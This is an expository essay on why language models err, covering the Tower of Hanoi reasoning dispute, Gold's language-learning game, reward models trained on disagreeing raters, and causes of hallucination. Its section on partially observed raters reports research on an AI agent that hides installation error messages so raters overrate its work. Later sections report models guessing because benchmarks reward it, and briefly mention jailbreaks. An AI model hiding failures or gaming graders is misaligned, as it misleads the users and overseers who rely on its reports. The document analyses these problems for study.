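Limits on length also restrict outputs, and they were central to a dispute about whether language models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 1,023 for ten.

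The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write fewer intermediate steps, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of fundamental limits on the models' reasoning.

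Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he wrote with the language model Claude Opus. The reply argued that long Tower of Hanoi solutions don't fit within the models' output limits, and that models could solve a 15-disk puzzle if they were allowed to write a program that generates the moves. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. The reply pointed out that some of these puzzles have no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. Lawsen later said he had meant the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes.

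The objection about the river-crossing puzzles is correct, since no model could have passed those tests. The limit on output length explains only some of the failures on Tower of Hanoi. At about ten tokens per move, a ten-disk puzzle takes roughly 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the models could write, while fifteen disks would take more than 300,000. Occasional mistakes may explain the failures on shorter puzzles. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would complete the 127 moves for seven disks without error 53% of the time, but the 1,023 moves for ten disks only 0.6% of the time.

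Later tests support both sides in part. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages to keep each answer short, and the models still failed at around eight disks. The models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which took over a million moves, by asking a language model for one move at a time and choosing each move by a vote among repeated answers. They also supplied the strategy, so the result shows that the model could carry out a long solution but not that it could find one. Raising the length limit alone would probably not have prevented the original failures, but changing how the system produced and checked its answers did prevent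 them.

### What a reader can tell from the text

Most chatbots show users only text, which limits what users can learn about the model. If a chatbot describes the conclusions of a 2021 study by a Dr Yamamoto, the study could be real or invented, and the text would read the same. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, argue that someone who sees only the text and lacks the resources to check it can't reliably tell which, however large or well trained the model is.

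Their first theorem compares a world where the study exists with one where it doesn't. An honest model should usually describe the study in the first world and usually decline to answer in the second. If the model's behaviour depends only on the question, it behaves the same way in both worlds, so it can't describe the study more than half the time in one and decline more than half the time in the other. The theorem is correct but has little bearing on trained models, because a model trained in a world where the study exists may have read about it, and would then have different weights from one trained in the other world.

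In the second theorem, the model can also consult documents, so it could behave differently in the two worlds. But a supervisor may be unable to train it to do so. If checking an answer takes more resources than the supervisor has, the supervisor sees the same question and answer in both worlds and gives the same reward. More rewards of this kind would not help, which makes this an identification problem. The supervisor could still check easier questions, though, and the theorem doesn't rule out that honest habits learned on those would carry over to the harder ones.

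Mason and Anand also tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They first asked the models how confident they were in their answers and scored the ratings by *AUC*, which here is the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a random fabrication. Random ratings would score about 0.5, but these models scored between 0.28 and 0.36, so they tended to be more confident when they were making things up. Reversing the ratings would give an AUC of 0.64 to 0.72, so the text contains some information about which answers are fabricated, though it misleads readers who take it at face value.

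Mason and Anand then used the model's token probabilities to compute the entropy of its prediction for each token in an answer. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many possible tokens. As a signal of fabrication, it had an AUC of 0.757, compared with 0.63 for answer length (fabrications tend to be longer).

To test how useful this is in practice, they used 200 questions, half of which had no answer and were designed to provoke fabrication. A checker could examine only 10%, 20% or 30% of the answers, and replaced any fabrications it found with a statement that the system couldn't answer. The table shows the percentage of responses that were right afterwards. The random-choice row is a calculation that assumes the checker corrects every error it examines.

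| How the checker chose answers | 10% checked | 20% checked | 30% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
| At random (calculated) | 78.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Longest answers | 79.2 | 82.8 | 87.6 |
| Token entropy | 81.7 | 86.7 | 90.2 |
| Token entropy, plus looking up citations | 81.1 | 87.7 | 91.8 |

Access to token probabilities raised accuracy by a modest 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points compared with answer length, without any retraining. The gain could be larger or smaller on questions that people actually ask, because probably far fewer than half of those are unanswerable. In a test on five other models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, entropy had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.88, even though Mason and Anand could see only the five most probable tokens at each step.

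Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next word, not whether the statement is true. For citations the signal was reversed, because the models were more certain when inventing references than when giving the details of real ones. For citations, the last row of the table therefore uses a lookup of whether the cited source exists instead.

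## Errors set by data that fit several hypotheses equally well

A learner with a suitable model class, a complete input and no restrictions on its output can still give wrong answers when two hypotheses predict the same data but imply different answers to the user's question. In Koopmans's market, for example, the true and false demand curves fit every observed price and quantity but implied different effects of a tax. Testing the learner on more data of the same kind can't reveal such an error, because both hypotheses get the same loss.

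The problem is common when a learner sees only correct examples, because no correct example can contradict a rule that permits too much. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, illustrate this with two languages (a *language* is any set of strings). One contains all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner who has seen a thousand strings, all of even length, can't tell which language they come from. If they come from the first, an odd-length string will turn up eventually, but no fixed number of examples guarantees one.

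### Gold's game

E. Mark Gold studied this problem in 1967 as a game. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, and shows the learner its strings one at a time. The opponent chooses the order and may repeat strings, but must eventually show every string in the language and none outside it. After each string, the learner names a language from the list, without hearing whether the guess is right. The learner wins if, from some point on, it always names the right language.

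Gold proved that for many lists no learner can win against every opponent. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give a version of the proof that uses sets of integers instead of sentences. In a simplified form, the list contains "all integers" and also "−1 and above", "−2 and above", "−3 and above" and so on. The opponent plays as follows:

1. Show −1, 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner names "−1 and above". A winning learner must do this eventually, because it would be the right answer if the opponent continued in this way for ever.
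2. Show −2, then continue upwards from the highest number so far until the learner names "−2 and above".
3. Do the same with −3, −4 and so on.

The opponent ends up showing every integer, so the right answer is "all integers". But the learner has given some other answer infinitely many times, so it loses.

In Gold's problem, the complete list of strings would determine which language is right, whereas in Koopmans's, even the full distribution of prices and quantities would not determine the demand curve. But after any finite number of strings in Gold's problem, several languages still fit, and no single rule for choosing among them works for every language that could be the true one.

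Dana Angluin showed in 1988 that learners can fail even when the examples are random rather than chosen by an opponent. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas strengthened her result in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024). They proved that if no learner can win Gold's game for a list of languages, then for every learner there is some language on the list, and some distribution over its strings, for which the learner's chance of naming the wrong language doesn't tend to zero.

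In 1980, Angluin worked out which lists of languages a learner can learn. Every language on the list needs a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its strings that is not wholly contained in any of its proper subsets on the list. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can name that language without risk that the true language is a smaller one inside it. The learner also needs a procedure for finding the tell-tales.

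In the integer game, the number −3 is a tell-tale for "−3 and above". "All integers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers fits inside "−s and above" for a large enough s. If "all integers" were not on the list, the learner could win by always naming the smallest set on the list that contains every number seen so far.

Every finite list of languages meets Angluin's condition, but the list of all *regular* languages, those that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise, does not. According to *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026), people have often taken such results to support the view that children need some innate knowledge to learn a language. But language models learn a great deal of grammar from text made up mostly of positive examples, which suggests that naming the exact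 language may be the wrong test.

### Producing valid strings

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the language to outputting a new string that belongs to it. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every *countable* list of infinite languages, meaning any list that someone could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. From some point on, every string the algorithm outputs is new and valid.

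Producing a valid new number is easy in the integer game, because one more than the largest number so far is always valid. For other lists of languages, an obvious method is to use the first language on the list that contains all the examples. This fails if a language that contains the true one and more comes earlier on the list, because no example will ever contradict it.

Their algorithm therefore prefers smaller languages. At step t it looks at the first t languages and discards any that don't contain all the examples. It calls a remaining language *critical* if it is a subset of every remaining language before it. It then outputs a new string from the last critical language.

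This works because the algorithm eventually sees an example missing from each earlier language that doesn't contain the whole true language, and discards that language. Once they are gone, the true language is critical, and every later critical language lies inside it. The last critical language is then the true language or part of it, so all its strings are valid. The algorithm never detects when it has reached this stage.

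Suppose the integer list starts with "all integers", followed by "−1 and above", "−2 and above" and so on, and the true set is "−5 and above". If the opponent shows −5 first, the algorithm considers only "all integers" at that step and might output −6, which is wrong. By step 6 it has reached "−5 and above", and all its later outputs are valid. If the true set is "all integers", the algorithm switches to a larger set whenever a new lowest number appears, so it never settles on one set, but its outputs are always valid.

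Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough for a learner to produce valid strings. If the two candidates are the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings, the learner needs no examples, since any even-length string is valid in both. The data may never show which language is true, but this doesn't matter for a question whose answer is the same under both.

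### Validity against breadth

A generator that avoids invalid strings may produce only a small part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan noticed that their algorithm could generate from smaller and smaller parts of the language, and asked whether this was unavoidable. Kalavasis and colleagues answered that it is for most interesting lists of candidate languages. They say that a generator has *breadth* if it can produce every string of the true language that it hasn't yet seen.

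The integer game shows the conflict between validity and breadth. Suppose the lowest number so far is −5. A generator that can output −6 risks an invalid output if the truth is "−5 and above", but one that can't output −6 lacks breadth if the truth is "all integers".

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that the same conflict exists for every list on which no learner can win Gold's game. Their proof assumes that a program can check whether the generator could ever produce a given string. Such a check is possible for any system that writes one token at a time and does a finite amount of computation for each, including language models that use tools.

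If a generator had both properties, its possible outputs would be exactly the unseen strings of the true language. A learner could then test whether an unseen string belongs to the language by checking whether the generator could produce it. Those tests would show which strings are invalid, and with that information the learner could win Gold's game, which is impossible for these lists.

This theorem places no limit on how rarely a model can make mistakes, because its definitions count a string as a possible output if its probability is above zero. A standard language model gives every string some probability, unless the sampling procedure removes unlikely tokens. Under these definitions, such a model has full breadth but is not valid, even if it produces an invalid string only once in a trillion attempts.

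Kalavasis and colleagues also tried weaker forms of breadth, such as letting the generator miss any finite number of strings. Generators whose set of possible outputs eventually stops changing still could not achieve this. In 2025, Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei found a better compromise, an algorithm that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a substantial fraction of the language.

Negative examples remove the conflict between validity and breadth. Suppose the opponent shows every possible string and correctly labels each one as valid or invalid. The learner can then name the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Each wrong language before the true one will eventually disagree with some label, so the learner eventually settles on the true language, whatever the countable list. In the integer game, a label showing that −6 is invalid would rule out "all integers".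 Once the learner has settled on the true language, it can generate from it with both validity and breadth.

Kalavasis and colleagues see this as evidence that human feedback after the initial training can reduce false outputs without making a model repetitive. This is plausible, but their proof requires correct labels that eventually cover every string. Human raters judge only a small sample of outputs, and some of their judgements are wrong.

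### How many examples generation needs

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm may need an enormous number of examples before its outputs become reliable. Arenas and colleagues studied how many examples guarantee success for a finite list of languages, whichever examples the opponent chooses. That number depends on the strings the languages share. If some group of languages has exactly 1,000 strings in common, an opponent can show the learner all of them. Any new string is then missing from at least one of the languages, so the learner can't be sure it is valid.

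One example uses just two languages over an alphabet of n numbered symbols. In the first language, each odd-numbered symbol may appear at most once, and each even-numbered symbol must appear at least once. The second language swaps these rules. Both languages are infinite, but a string belongs to both only if it contains each symbol exactly once. There are n! such strings, which is about 3.6 million for 10 symbols and 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for 20. A learner could see all of them and still not know how to produce a valid new string.

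The table shows their results for four kinds of language. *Context-free* languages have grammars that allow unlimited nesting, such as brackets within brackets. In *locally threshold testable* languages, whether a string belongs depends on how it begins and ends and on how often certain short pieces occur in it. *Pattern* languages come from filling in the blanks of a template, such as "any word written twice".

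| Kind of language | Examples needed to guarantee valid output in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Context-free | no program can compute a sufficient number, even for two languages |
| Regular | doubly exponential in the number of languages |
| Locally threshold testable | exponential |
| Pattern | at least exponential |

Arenas and colleagues prove that a sample size of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is sufficient for three regular languages over two letters, each recognised by a machine with ten states. They also construct families of regular languages for which the required sample size actually grows doubly exponentially. The result for pattern languages is surprising because these are among the few well-known families for which a learner can win Gold's original game.

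The proof for context-free languages relies on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops. Arenas and colleagues show how to turn any program into two grammars that share exactly 2ᵗ strings if the program stops after t steps. If someone could compute a sufficient number of examples m for the two languages, 2ᵗ would be less than m. Running the program for log₂ m steps would then show whether it ever stops, which contradicts Turing's theorem.

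These are worst cases, and ordinary examples may be much more informative. In the two-language example, a single string that repeats an even-numbered symbol shows that the first language is the true one. A learner needs a huge sample only if such strings are very rare or an opponent withholds them. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with random examples, the chance of an invalid output falls exponentially as the sample grows for every countable list, but the constants depend on the distribution. So the bounds show only that generation in the limit can be possible yet require an infeasibly large sample, not that language models need one.

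### Equal loss and different behaviour

A language model can reach the lowest possible loss and still behave unpredictably on text that its training distribution never produces. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue this in *Position: Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*. The loss averages over text from the training distribution, so it does not depend on how a model continues a prompt that has zero probability under that distribution. Two models can therefore have the same minimal loss but continue such a prompt differently, just as x² and x|x| agree for positive x and differ for negative x.

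Their main example is a language of strings such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Two rules define it: a string must have equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a may follow a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it never occurs in training. A model could still obey the first rule by adding "bb", which makes three of each letter, but the training data doesn't require it to.

Reizinger and colleagues trained small transformers on this language, then gave them eight-letter prompts that no continuation could make grammatical. They measured how often the finished string had equal numbers of a's and b's. They also trained two more sets of models with extra examples that began with ungrammatical prompts. The extra examples broke the equal-numbers rule in one set and followed it in the other.

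| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Continuations that kept the numbers equal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples that break the rule | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that follow the rule | 0.0199 | 83% |

The behaviour is completely different even though the losses are nearly the same. The extra examples helped because they were a different kind of data. A larger sample of the ordinary data would not have helped, because the training set already contained every string in the language up to 256 letters long, fewer than 130 in all.

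The two altered sets show that models with nearly equal loss can behave differently, but ordinary training might never produce models like these. The variation among the ordinary models is better evidence of a practical problem. Across 20 random starting points, the share of continuations that kept the numbers equal ranged from 34% to 63%. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the models' partial success to *inductive bias*, the tendency of an architecture and training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

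Real text is so varied that few prompts have a probability of exactly zero. If every prompt has some probability, a model with exactly the minimal loss must continue all of them correctly, but a model with almost the minimal loss can still get some wrong. Reizinger and colleagues prove this for *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. They start with a model that can do this and alter its probabilities on such prompts so that its second choice of answer becomes its first. The loss barely changes because, in the setting they study, prompts made up of many examples in a fixed format are extremely rare in training.

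The change raises the loss on each affected prompt by at most about 0.7 nats. If one training sequence in a million has this form, the average loss rises by less than a millionth of a nat, which no realistic test would detect. But the proof uses a different altered model for each number of examples, and a model altered for prompts with 50 examples could still learn from prompts with 40. So the proof shows that a low loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning, but not that trained models are likely to lack it.

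Two models that respond identically to every prompt may respond differently after further training, because different weights can compute the same function. Reizinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which models with the same loss before fine-tuning differed by 10% in accuracy afterwards. More of the original data can't show which of two such models will adapt better to a new task, but fine-tuning both and comparing the results can.

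### Comparisons from people who disagree

Developers also train chatbots on human judgements, in a process called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters choose the better of two responses, and a *reward model* learns to give each response a score that predicts their choices. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b, where u is the score, is:

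P(a preferred to b) = e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b))

The formula assumes that one set of scores describes everyone's preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when choices also depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences the rater but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's identity and the standard the rater was told to apply.

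They assume unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a reward model that can give any score to any response. They prove that the reward model then ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response beats the others. The reason is that in the best fit each response's predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Since a higher score raises the predicted win rate against every rival, the response that wins more often must have the higher score. (The ranking is the same if training also penalises large scores, as their theorem allows.)

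Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

Response B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer response A to B. The best-fitting scores imply that A beats B only 42% of the time. Without response C, A would get the highest score, so the result depends on which other responses the developers include.

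Part of this error comes from the model class, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three win rates. A more flexible model could reproduce them, but it still wouldn't show which response is best for the raters on average, because the comparisons don't measure how strongly each rater prefers one response to another. The table gives two sets of values that produce the same choices.

| | Majority's values for A, B, C | Minority's values for A, B, C | Average value of A | Average value of B |
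|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Second case | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

B is much better in the first case and A in the second. If raters always choose the response they value more, no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain one unit each if the chatbot leaves the grant out, while the other 20% lose ten. Leaving it out then makes users worse off by 1.2 units on average, but users prefer it in 80% of comparisons.

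Asking for numerical ratings instead of comparisons would help. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that with unlimited ratings, least squares converges to the average value of each response. However, this requires people to use the rating scale in the same way. Someone who rates everything either 0 or 10 would have more influence than someone who stays between 4 and 6.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority in the three-response example claimed to rank the responses A, C, B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A would then win with 0.6, as the majority wants.

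Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a remedy, in which the reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score. A wide range is a sign that hidden context may matter. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no record of which standard applied to each comparison, and it detected the conflict between the two.

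The method also helped against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot do something its developers trained it to refuse. Many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness, so responses to them have a wide range of scores. Penalising responses for uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to prefer the jailbroken ones.

The method can show that raters disagree, but it can't recover information that the comparisons lack. It would give the same result for both cases in the table of values because both produce the same data. If developers recorded each rater's group, they would see the two rankings, but they would still need some other measure of how much each group cares.

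### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters may agree completely about what they want and still give misleading feedback, because they can't see everything the system did. Suppose an AI agent installs software, and raters judge its work from the final screen. They score it 1 if they believe the installation worked and 0 if they see an error message. A careful method works 80% of the time and shows an error message when it fails. A quick method works 50% of the time but hides all error messages.

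| Method | Installations that work | Average score from raters |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with errors visible | 80% | 0.8 |
| Quick, with errors hidden | 50% | 1.0 |

If the raters take a screen without error messages to mean success, training will favour the quick method, and more ratings will only make the reward model more certain of the wrong ranking. The ratings fit two hypotheses equally well: that users want working software, and that they want a screen without error messages.

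*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, analyses this problem using a model in which raters score what they believe happened. Unlimited feedback therefore teaches the system to maximise the value of what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that if the resulting behaviour is not the best for the raters, it must differ from the best behaviour in at least one of two ways. In *deceptive inflation*, the system makes raters overestimate its performance, as in the paper's example of an agent that hides error messages during an installation. In *overjustification*, the system gives up some real performance to correct raters who would otherwise underestimate it. An agent might spend so long producing detailed progress reports that it finishes less work.

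Lang and colleagues also considered developers who know exactly how raters form their beliefs. These developers can sometimes work out the true values from the ratings, but in other cases different values would produce the same ratings. In the installation example, raters never knowingly score a hidden failure, so developers can't tell from the ratings alone how bad one is. Raters could settle the question by trying to run the software before they give a score.

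## Why language models state falsehoods, and which causes more data removes

Language models sometimes state plausible falsehoods, which researchers call *hallucinations*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers have blamed such errors on rare facts, on the way developers grade models and on the limits of computation. Whether more data would help depends on the cause.

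### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what she had for lunch last Tuesday, can't be worked out from general rules. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a calibrated model must state falsehoods about such arbitrary facts at a rate close to the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala group statements to which a language model gives the same probability. The model is calibrated if statements from each group appear as often in its output as in real text.

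The share of facts seen once matters because of an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose the training data contain n independent statements, and each states fact i with probability pᵢ. Take one statement out and check whether its fact appears among the other n − 1. The chance that it doesn't is:

sum over all facts of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once in the data. It is also the chance that a new statement contains a fact missing from the n − 1 statements before it. Anyone with the data can therefore count the facts that appear once to estimate the *unseen mass*, the probability that the next statement in real text contains a fact absent from the data.

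A calibrated model must produce unseen statements at least about as often as real text does. If it gives them different probabilities from the seen ones, calibration makes the two rates equal. If it puts seen and unseen statements in the same group, the unseen ones take up even more of its output, because there are far more of them. In real text these statements are true, but the model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all the possible ones are false. With 99% probability over the training data, this gives:

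falsehood rate ≥ share seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The formula assumes that, given the training data, no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Suppose 200,000 of a million training statements contain a fact that appears only once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every true fact. A perfectly calibrated model then states falsehoods at least 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%, of the time. Kalai and Vempala also construct a nearly calibrated model whose falsehood rate is no higher than the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, so no general lower bound could be much higher than theirs.

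This formula is useless for birthdays because each person has only 364 wrong dates, which makes the third term 300/364, or 0.82. Kalai and colleagues prove a newer bound that works for birthdays and also covers prompts and "I don't know" answers. Under this bound, with 100 million examples, 20% of them seen once, a perfectly calibrated model gets at least 18% of its answers wrong.

### Whether the stock of facts grows too

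More data removes these falsehoods only if the number of facts grows more slowly than the data. If each of n statements gives one of N facts, chosen uniformly at random, the expected share of statements whose fact appears only once is about e^(−n/N).

| Statements | Share seen once, stock fixed at 1 million facts | Share seen once, stock always equal to the number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 37% |
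| 5 million | 0.7% | 37% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 37% |

If the stock of facts is fixed, ten times the data almost eliminates the problem. The unseen mass tends to zero for any fixed distribution of facts, although it may fall as slowly as it did for the learner that memorised whole numbers. If every new batch of text brings new people and events, the share need not fall at all. Kalai and Vempala assume a world that doesn't change, but one can apply their bound separately at each corpus size.

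They point out that in many kinds of data a constant fraction of distinct items appears exactly once, however large the dataset. The bound can still fall as the dataset grows, because it depends on the share of all statements, rather than of distinct facts, that state a fact appearing only once. If 100 million statements cover 10 million facts and half of those facts appear once, the share is 5%. If a corpus ten times larger covers 50 million facts and half of them appear once, the share is 2.5%.

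More data can also make a guarantee disappear without making the model more accurate. In Kalai and Vempala's version of the bound with weaker assumptions, one error term increases with n. *Innovation* (2026) notes that this version guarantees nothing once the corpus is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

The bound doesn't explain every falsehood that models invent. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so references to most books and articles probably appear several times in a large corpus. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, and suggest that it may lack the capacity to store them all. If so, more text would not help, but a larger model or a database of references might.

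### Recognising a valid statement

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument beyond rare facts by comparing the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them. They mix valid statements from real text with an equal number of random errors, and ask a classifier to separate them. Any language model can act as the classifier. If there are E possible errors, it accepts a statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E and rejects the rest. Let V be the number of valid statements and c the classifier's error rate. Then:

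falsehood rate ≥ 2c − V/E − δ

Here δ is the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often real text contains them.

To see why this holds, suppose δ is zero and the classifier accepts 10% of the errors. The model gives each of those errors a probability above 1/E, so it must produce one of them more than 10% of the time. Suppose the classifier also rejects 10% of the valid statements in real text. Because δ is zero, the model must produce statements below the threshold 10% of the time, and valid statements below the threshold can make up at most V/E of its total output. The model's falsehood rate is therefore at least 20% minus V/E, where 20% is twice the classifier's overall error rate.

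Standard pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because if a model produced the statements above the threshold too often or too rarely, rescaling their probabilities would lower its training loss. A model that always answered "I don't know" would state no falsehoods, but it would have a large δ and be a poor model of text. Kalavasis and colleagues studied a similar conflict between validity and breadth.

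The bound applies whatever makes valid statements hard to recognise, but the remedy depends on the cause. Kalai and colleagues illustrate an inadequate model class with a *trigram* model, which predicts each word from the previous two. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it trains on. A model that uses the whole sentence can get both right.

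Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same category. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out the word and reliably finds one D. They assume that the two models had similar training data, which makes the model a likelier cause of the errors than the data. Tokenization also contributes, because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K and has to learn how each one is spelled.

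Other questions take too much computation to answer. Studying more messages won't let a model decrypt a well-encrypted one without the key, although "I don't know" would be a valid answer.

A model may also make errors because a question is unlike anything in its training data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be unusual enough to mislead some models. More text of the same kind would add few such questions, so fixing these errors requires different data.

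Training data can also be wrong. If 30% of the texts that answer a question repeat a misconception, a calibrated model will repeat it about 30% of the time, and more text of the same kind will bring that rate closer to 30%. Always giving the most common answer would help here, but not when most of the texts are wrong.

### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train models further and could teach them to admit ignorance. Further training can also make a model less calibrated, as reinforcement learning did with GPT-4, so a bound for calibrated models needn't apply to a finished chatbot. Kalai and colleagues argue that falsehoods persist partly because most tests discourage answering "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give that answer no credit.

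If a model has probability p of being right, and a right answer earns one point, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering becomes:

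p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). Answering then has an expected score of -0.6 points for a model that is 60% sure and 0.2 points for one that is 80% sure.

Scores for current models show how much the choice of grading matters. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, has an index that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The index's scale implies that it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is the proposed scheme with t at 0.5. The table uses scores that Artificial Analysis published in 2026 for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and, in September, Claude Fable 5.1. The percentages wrong and the last column are calculated from those scores.

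| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Neither, including refusals (%) | Score with a 1-point penalty | Score with a 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | −54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 | −11 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 43 | −5 |

GPT-5.5 is more accurate than Gemini but scores lower when each wrong answer loses a point. With a 3-point penalty, all three would score below a model that never answered, though they might guess less if the instructions mentioned the penalty. A model can also have a low rate of false answers without knowing much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis's September results, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly every question it would have got wrong.

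We can't tell from these scores why a model guessed. Some answers marked wrong may not be false. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a test that requires an exact match may reject a valid answer that isn't on its list.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again argue that grading models on accuracy encourages guessing. The incentive is real, but developers would have to train the same model with and without it to find out how much guessing it causes. Retraining may not always be necessary, since *I-CALM* (2026) cites evidence that prompt instructions can change how often a model abstains.

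More data would leave fewer questions to guess at, but a model would still gain by guessing on the rest. Search has the same limitation, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, since some questions have no available answer, but that falsehoods are avoidable because a model can abstain.

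### Are falsehoods unavoidable?

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) use the theory of computation to reach the opposite conclusion. They start with any collection of models that a program could list, with a separate entry for each model after each possible amount of training. They label the entries h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, and number all possible questions in the same way. They then define the truth so that the right answer to question 1 differs from h₁'s answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from h₂'s, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong about at least one question.

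A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. Let the right answer to question i differ from the answer given by each of the first i models, so that model h₅, for example, is wrong about question 5 and every question after it. More training doesn't help, because the further-trained version is already on the list.

This argument is weak because it defines the truth so as to contradict the models. It shows only that every model is wrong in some conceivable world, which may not be ours. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never states a falsehood because it looks up a fixed set of answers, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise replies "I don't know". The theorem would apply to this system only in a world where some sum had a different answer, such as one where 3 + 8 isn't 11.

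Xu and colleagues exempt models that never answer, and say their theorem doesn't cover models with access to outside knowledge. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) restates the problem as a trade-off between abstaining to avoid falsehoods and guaranteeing answers to a large set of questions.

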